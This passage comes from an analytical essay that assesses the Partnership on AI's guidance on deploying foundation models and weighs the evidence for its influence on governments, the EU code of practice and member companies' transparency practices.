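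Outside commentary has mostly focused on this advice. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, read it as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. They did not discuss PAI's reasons, but their argument counts against the advice. They held that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. For many kinds of misuse, they found the evidence "quite limited". Studies of bioweapons, for example, had counted information as dangerous that was also on Wikipedia. They also argued that open models spread power more widely and let outsiders examine how the models work. If that is right, PAI asked developers to give up real benefits because of a risk that had not been demonstrated.

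*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) took a position closer to PAI's. It recommended that developers and governments recognise that some models are too risky to open at first, and suggested staged release as an alternative. It went further than PAI by recommending that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, because developers "may not voluntarily adopt" the standards. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the paper, and the Centre's head of policy had helped with PAI's guidance, so the overlap is not independent support.

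Boucher, a blogger who has worked in trust and safety, selected the frontier and open options on PAI's website and summed up the resulting guidance as "don't do that". Boucher doubted that this would make sense in every situation, found the underlying ideas of safety "squishy and undefined", and preferred to let the people who use the models decide. This is only one person's blog post, but the complaint about vagueness is fair for the reasons above.

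In a 2024 submission to the US government, PAI repeated that developers should probe a frontier model for dangers, and test their safeguards, before releasing it openly (Partnership on AI, 2024). But it wanted government to restrict open models in particular only where the best available evidence showed that this was necessary and proportionate to a risk specific to open weights. The two positions are compatible, since a careful developer can do more than the law demands. Under this approach, developers would decide whether to release a model openly until such evidence existed.

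Few outsiders have assessed the guidance as a whole. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* appears in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, but the OECD does not vet or endorse what it lists, and the entry includes no examples of use.

### The 2024 expansion

The public comments persuaded PAI that it had placed too much responsibility on model providers alone, according to its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub, the code-sharing site, and in July it published the results as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The document divides 15 strategies among four groups: providers, adapters who retrain models for a particular purpose, hosting services that let others download or run models, and developers who build applications on them.

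PAI illustrates the division with sexual images that people make of others without their consent. The provider can keep harmful material out of the training data, and the provider and adapters can both add filters. A hosting service can enforce its rules against models tailored to produce such images, and an application developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. The others can act without relying on the original provider, which has little control once the weights are public.

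The expansion is more realistic about open models than the 2023 text. In 2023 PAI had asked providers of these models to build in safety features that users could not easily remove. By 2024 it acknowledged that people can retrain an open model to get round its safeguards. It also admitted that other measures have drawbacks. A licence that bans harmful uses, for instance, is difficult to enforce and may drive users to models with fewer restrictions.

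The expansion is no stricter, though. In the checklist for open general-purpose models in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI (PAI) tells providers that they "should" filter their training data, but it presents most of the other strategies as things that companies "can" or "could" do. For example, it says hosting services could review a model's documents before accepting it, but immediately warns that this might turn them from neutral platforms into publishers. GitHub welcomed the document as "an important step forward" in *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024). This praise also came from a participant, since GitHub had co-hosted the workshop and PAI names it as one of the hosting services.

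That November, PAI added two more checklists for frontier models. The one for restricted access keeps all 22 guidelines. The other, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for closed deployment, has only eight and covers models that a company builds into its own products without releasing them separately. It omits outside evaluation (beyond red-teaming), public reporting, monitoring after release and incident reporting. These omissions are difficult to justify, since a model inside a popular product can affect as many people as one sold through an interface, and PAI expected such deployment to become more common. In the same checklist, PAI also asks companies to disclose red-teaming findings in line with its "guidance below on public reporting", but the checklist contains no such guidance.

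### How the text has aged

In the 2023 version, a model could count as frontier if it met any one of four criteria. Three of them compare the model with the current state of the art, so their thresholds rise as the field advances. The fourth, which stays fixed, is that the provider lets the model execute commands or take actions directly in the real world.

Many ordinary products now meet the 2023 test. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that books a restaurant table and sends the invitations. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads PAI's safety work and led the writing of the guidance, writes in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that such systems, called AI agents, are "already executing transactions, accessing sensitive data". Read literally, the 2023 guidance would apply all 22 guidelines to the provider of a booking assistant,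 including the one on severe risks to jobs, and would advise against publishing its model's weights at first.

PAI loosened its test for frontier models in November 2024. Under the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for frontier models with restricted access, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria, the fourth of which now mentions "agentic AI". Because PAI does not specify how many criteria are enough, providers of simple agents can argue that their models are not frontier, but so can providers of powerful ones.

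The request for outside testing remains more relevant. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes a survey in which fewer than 10% of agent developers reported external safety evaluations and fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy. Not all of these developers train their own models, so the 2023 guidance would not have covered them all, but the outside testing that PAI called a minimum for frontier models was still rare among AI agents.

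PAI's September 2025 reports on agents offer a better way of sorting them. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes more monitoring where an agent's actions have high stakes or are hard to undo, and where the agent has more tools and memory. An agent that transfers money would therefore need closer monitoring than one that drafts a CV. *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that governments gather evidence first, partly through the regulatory sandboxes that Access Now had rejected, "rather than advancing prescriptive regulations".

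## What governments and member companies did with PAI's work

Access Now left PAI because it saw no change in how the member companies behaved. PAI's reports mostly contain other kinds of evidence, such as the number of officials at its events or the agencies that cited its papers. The weakest evidence shows only that PAI was present when a government or company discussed AI. Evidence that somebody cited its work is stronger, and evidence that somebody adopted its text is stronger still. The strongest evidence would show that an organisation changed its conduct because of PAI, which requires knowing what the organisation would otherwise have done.

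### Forums and summits

PAI held its first Policy Forum in London in October 2023, as part of the AI Fringe, a series of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit. The forum took place on 24 and 25 October, according to PAI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, and had government participants from 10 countries, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. PAI's anniversary timeline places the first forum in New York, but PAI probably confused it with the forum it held there in September 2024, which drew officials from eight countries according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Both annual reports describe the discussions but name no government decision that came out of them.

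PAI also appointed a Policy Steering Committee of 14 experts that October. It now lists 19 members, including Karine Perset of the OECD and Elham Tabassi, who contributed to a 2024 report on AI-generated content by the US standards agency NIST. The committee advises PAI, so it shows that people close to government inform PAI's work, but it is little evidence that PAI influences governments.

At the AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, Finlay chaired one of eight roundtables, on what national policymakers should do about AI. Ministers from Britain, Canada and Singapore chaired three of the others, so this was a prominent role for the head of a small nonprofit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises Finlay's session in six points, including that regulation can drive innovation and that governments need to build up their own expertise. It does not mention PAI's Model Deployment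 Guidance, published eight days before the summit.

PAI's annual report says that Finlay attended the UK AI Safety Summit "to represent civil society". That is an odd description, since most of her board's directors came from large technology and AI companies, and it would not have reassured a group that thought civil society was losing ground inside PAI. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay praised the civil society groups that took part, but also wrote that she was reminded of "who is not in the room".

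In July 2026 Finlay co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Her standing with governments had clearly risen since 2021. Co-leading a session shows only that she took part, though, and it is too early to know whether the UN will take up the common rules that she and Costa Rica's science minister proposed afterwards.

### Citations by US agencies

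PAI lists seven citations by US government bodies for 2024: three by NIST and one each by the Department of Labor, the State Department, the aid agency USAID and the telecommunications agency NTIA. At least two of the NIST links lead to drafts. According to PAI's timeline, US government bodies had already cited ABOUT ML, a project from Lyons's time, in 2020 and 2022, so some of the 2024 citations would probably have come without the new policy department.

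The citations vary greatly in how much they draw on PAI's work. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which surveys ways to label and detect AI-generated content, goes a little beyond citation. It describes case studies that PAI had gathered from companies and broadcasters, and draws lessons from them. For example, it suggests that using a spoken notice and an on-screen one together may serve a news video's audience better, and that developers may limit risks by first giving new labelling tools to users they trust. But NIST also told readers to treat the cases as "self-reported", because the participating organisations had submitted them.

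PAI had less success when it asked NIST to change the draft. Its first request, in Partnership on AI (2024), was that NIST use two of PAI's preferred terms throughout. "Direct disclosure" means a label that people can see or hear, and "indirect disclosure" means a signal that software reads, such as a hidden watermark. PAI argued that the terms would remind readers of the technical signals' purpose, since people benefit from a signal only once it leads to something they notice. In the final report, NIST introduces both as names that people sometimes use, but organises the survey around other terms.

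PAI also wanted more on the social side, including research on whether labels help audiences understand what they are looking at. The final report calls for more research on how people respond to labels, but it is unclear whether PAI's comments led to this. NIST consulted widely and thanks "the community" for its comments without saying who asked for what. The report is an overview of techniques and imposes no duties on companies.

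The Labor Department citation is much weaker. PAI links to an October 2024 press release, *Department of Labor releases AI Best Practices roadmap for developers, employers*, in which the US Department of Labor quotes Finlay. She welcomes the department's advice on AI and workers and says it builds on PAI's Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity. The department published her statement, but the claim that it drew on PAI's work is hers. The advice was also short-lived as policy. It followed from an executive order by President Biden, and the press release now carries a notice that some releases from before 20 January 2025 may not reflect current policies.

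### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers PAI a better chance of showing that a government adopted its ideas, because companies that choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025.

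Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how PAI joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts, drawing on the Model Deployment Guidance. PAI says the final text reflects most of its recommendations, and some overlap supports this. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and some must have outsiders evaluate their models. PAI had asked frontier developers to do both in 2023.

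Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code, and PAI was not alone in proposing outside testing. Another roundtable at the 2023 summit, chaired by a British minister, had also called for benchmarks from trusted third parties. PAI does not show which of its recommendations changed which clauses, so its claim of influence is hard to check. PAI also wanted more detail on what developers should publish and legal protection for outside evaluators, but it did not get everything it wanted. The code mostly requires developers to give information to regulators and to the companies that build on their models, and only encourages them to consider telling the public.

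According to the timeline in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to signing the code in July 2025, while Meta refused. Meta, which remained a Partner, had helped write PAI's guidance but had evidently not become more willing to accept similar practices once they were tied to law.

### What Partners adopted

PAI's clearest examples of adoption concern data workers, such as the people who label training data. In 2021, PAI published recommendations on how to hire and treat them. By its own account, Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022, and OpenAI committed to them for the development of GPT-4 and later versions.

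These are the right kind of commitments to look for, because they concern what a company does for people with little power over it. They also go further than Meta's use of PAI's advice on publishing research, which Meta cited when it released its OPT-175B language model in 2022. However, the effect on workers is unknown, because PAI does not report whether adopting the text led DeepMind or OpenAI to pay data workers more or treat them better. In 2026, PAI reviewed 13 foundation model developers and found that they had not published research on the risks of worker abuse or on how they source labour.

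PAI's Synthetic Media Framework is a more demanding test, because organisations sign up to it by name. It launched in February 2023 with 10 supporters and had 18 by the time of that year's annual report, including the BBC, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. PAI required each supporter to produce a case study, which is the closest its work comes to a reporting duty. PAI published 16 case studies in 2024, including one of its own, and the last three, from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa, in 2025.

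The supporters wrote about themselves, and mostly about things they had done. Three that NIST describes are typical of the material:

- OpenAI used a classifier to detect images made with its DALL-E model.
- The BBC used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity, and told viewers so in the narration and in captions.
- Adobe built C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of content came from, into its Firefly image generator.

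NIST found trade-offs in the cases, such as between making labels accurate and making them widely available. A supporter can also admit a difficulty in a case study, and some readers may learn more from that than from a success. But neither NIST's summary nor PAI's annual reports name a supporter that broke the Framework. A company that picks its own example is unlikely to pick one it would rather hide, and one project is weak evidence of how a platform the size of TikTok treats synthetic media in general.

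It is also unclear how much the Framework changed its supporters' behavior. Adobe had commercial reasons of its own to mark AI-generated images, and a public broadcaster would have had to explain altered faces to its viewers even if it had not joined. PAI wrote in 2023 that the Framework was "scaling our impact to the billions of users" whom its supporters reach. That figure measures the size of the supporters' audiences. To measure the Framework's effect, PAI would need to know how many of those users saw a label they would not otherwise have seen.

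There is less evidence that others have used the Model Deployment Guidance. In its report for 2023, PAI counts three citations of it by Partners but does not name them there. Outside use is most likely in two of the US documents that PAI lists for 2024, NIST's draft on the misuse of foundation models and NTIA's report on open models, which cover similar topics. Otherwise, PAI itself has been the main user. It drew on the guidance for its comments on the EU code and for two reviews of the industry.

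### Tracking progress in public

In its 2021 plan, PAI promised regular public reports on Partners' progress. It published what it calls its inaugural Progress Report in 2025. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt collected more than 70 examples of how organisations track what happens after they release a model. The obstacles they listed included company incentives that discourage such tracking, and they recommended that policymakers explore where rules were needed. This recommendation is notable because PAI mainly produces voluntary guidance, and it is close to what Access Now had argued.

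Partnership on AI's follow-up, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), came closer to an audit. The same two authors reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). PAI then rated the progress of the leading companies, and of the others, between 2025 and 2026.

| Practice | Leading companies | Rest of the field |
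|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI gives both) |
| Research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI concluded that the public knows more than before about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. It also criticised the trend towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws. An advantage of this review over the case studies is that a company could not avoid it by declining to write something. However, its ratings are for two groups, so they do not show which companies are behind.

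Researchers outside PAI have found a decline in AI developers' transparency scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose, and disclosure is a large part of what they agree to under voluntary commitments. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over*, the overall score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Changes in the companies or the questions can explain some of a fall like this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers were steadily adopting shared norms. Wan and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, presented their results as a guide to where "more aggressive policy interventions" are necessary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged that responsible AI was progressing unevenly and more slowly than the technology was spreading.

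One detail of the index is more favourable to PAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports and six for which the researchers had to write them. Five of the 13 companies (Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI) appear on PAI's latest list of Partners, and all five submitted reports, compared with two of the other eight. Partners may therefore be more willing to be scrutinised. But the numbers are small, and Ransbotham's objection applies, since companies that cooperate with researchers are also the kind that join PAI. A company can also submit a report without disclosing much in it.

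PAI wants the Global AI Progress Hub to supply the proof that Finlay said the field lacks. PAI will manage the site and begin with Partners' entries, then add other organisations and the commitments that governments make at AI summits. Its announcement names two early contributors (Partnership on AI, 2026). BBC StoryWorks had already produced a branded video series for PAI, and the think tank New America is contributing a series on AI for middle powers. Neither develops frontier models, so the first entries PAI mentioned will not help show what frontier developers do.

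PAI describes the annual assessment of these entries, called Measures of Progress, as independent, and Finlay spoke of a "verified" baseline. But PAI has not explained who will verify an entry, whether the checkers will see anything a company has not chosen to share, or what happens when an entry is wrong. The 2026 transparency report was stronger in one way, because PAI's researchers chose the companies, whereas companies will choose whether to enter the Hub. But the Hub could add information that companies have never published.

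### What the companies built without PAI

Some of the same companies have also set up their own bodies. In July 2023, three months before PAI released its guidance, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of advanced models. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, an AFP story in Digital Journal, described plans for a self-regulatory organisation based on a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American brokers and can fine or expel them.

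Google and OpenAI are Partners. Anthropic helped write the 2023 guidance but is not listed as a Partner in PAI's reports for 2023 or 2025. When these companies wanted a body that might set binding standards for them, they did not base it on PAI. PAI was a poor fit because it cannot enforce anything and most of its Partners do not build models. Still, the choice suggests that the leading developers regard PAI as a place to consult others and prefer to settle the rules among themselves.

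This may also be a reason to keep PAI. A standards body run by three competitors will have less room for unions and rights groups, and may deserve Ochigame's criticism of voluntary rules more than PAI does. PAI at least has critics among its members, though they can influence the new body through PAI only if the companies are willing to bring its rules to PAI for comment.

### The argument that influence is slow

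PAI's best reply to this record is that norms spread slowly and people forget where they came from. After its Geneva forum in July 2026, PAI praised Switzerland's unhurried, participatory policymaking. Its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) argued that people tend to want to carry out solutions reached this way, whereas other solutions have to be forced on them. On this view, citation counts will always understate what PAI does, because an engineer or official who picks up an idea at a workshop rarely credits the workshop.

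C2PA is the best example. By PAI's own account, conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting inspired the coalition behind the standard. If so, the meeting led to a standard that doesn't carry PAI's name but that Adobe has built into a product and NIST discusses in its report. Because the meeting took place under Lyons, it is better evidence for the practice of convening than for the 2021 strategy.

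In other cases, PAI's influence is hard to trace. At the 2023 summit, a roundtable that Finlay did not chair warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after release. PAI had given developers much the same warning a week earlier. Participants may have read PAI's warning, or they may have reached the same obvious conclusion themselves, since anyone can copy a released model's files.

The argument applies equally well whether PAI's work succeeded or failed. Lyons made a version of it in 2020, when PAI's programmes were two years old, and PAI has now had a decade. The argument is also less true of PAI's Partners than of other organisations, because PAI can ask its Partners what they did. It could publish which baseline practices each company follows, when the company started and whether PAI's guidance influenced it, and list the companies that declined to answer. Participants at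 the forum in Geneva heard that many companies have not formally committed to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and that enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have. PAI could start by finding out which of its Partners this applies to.
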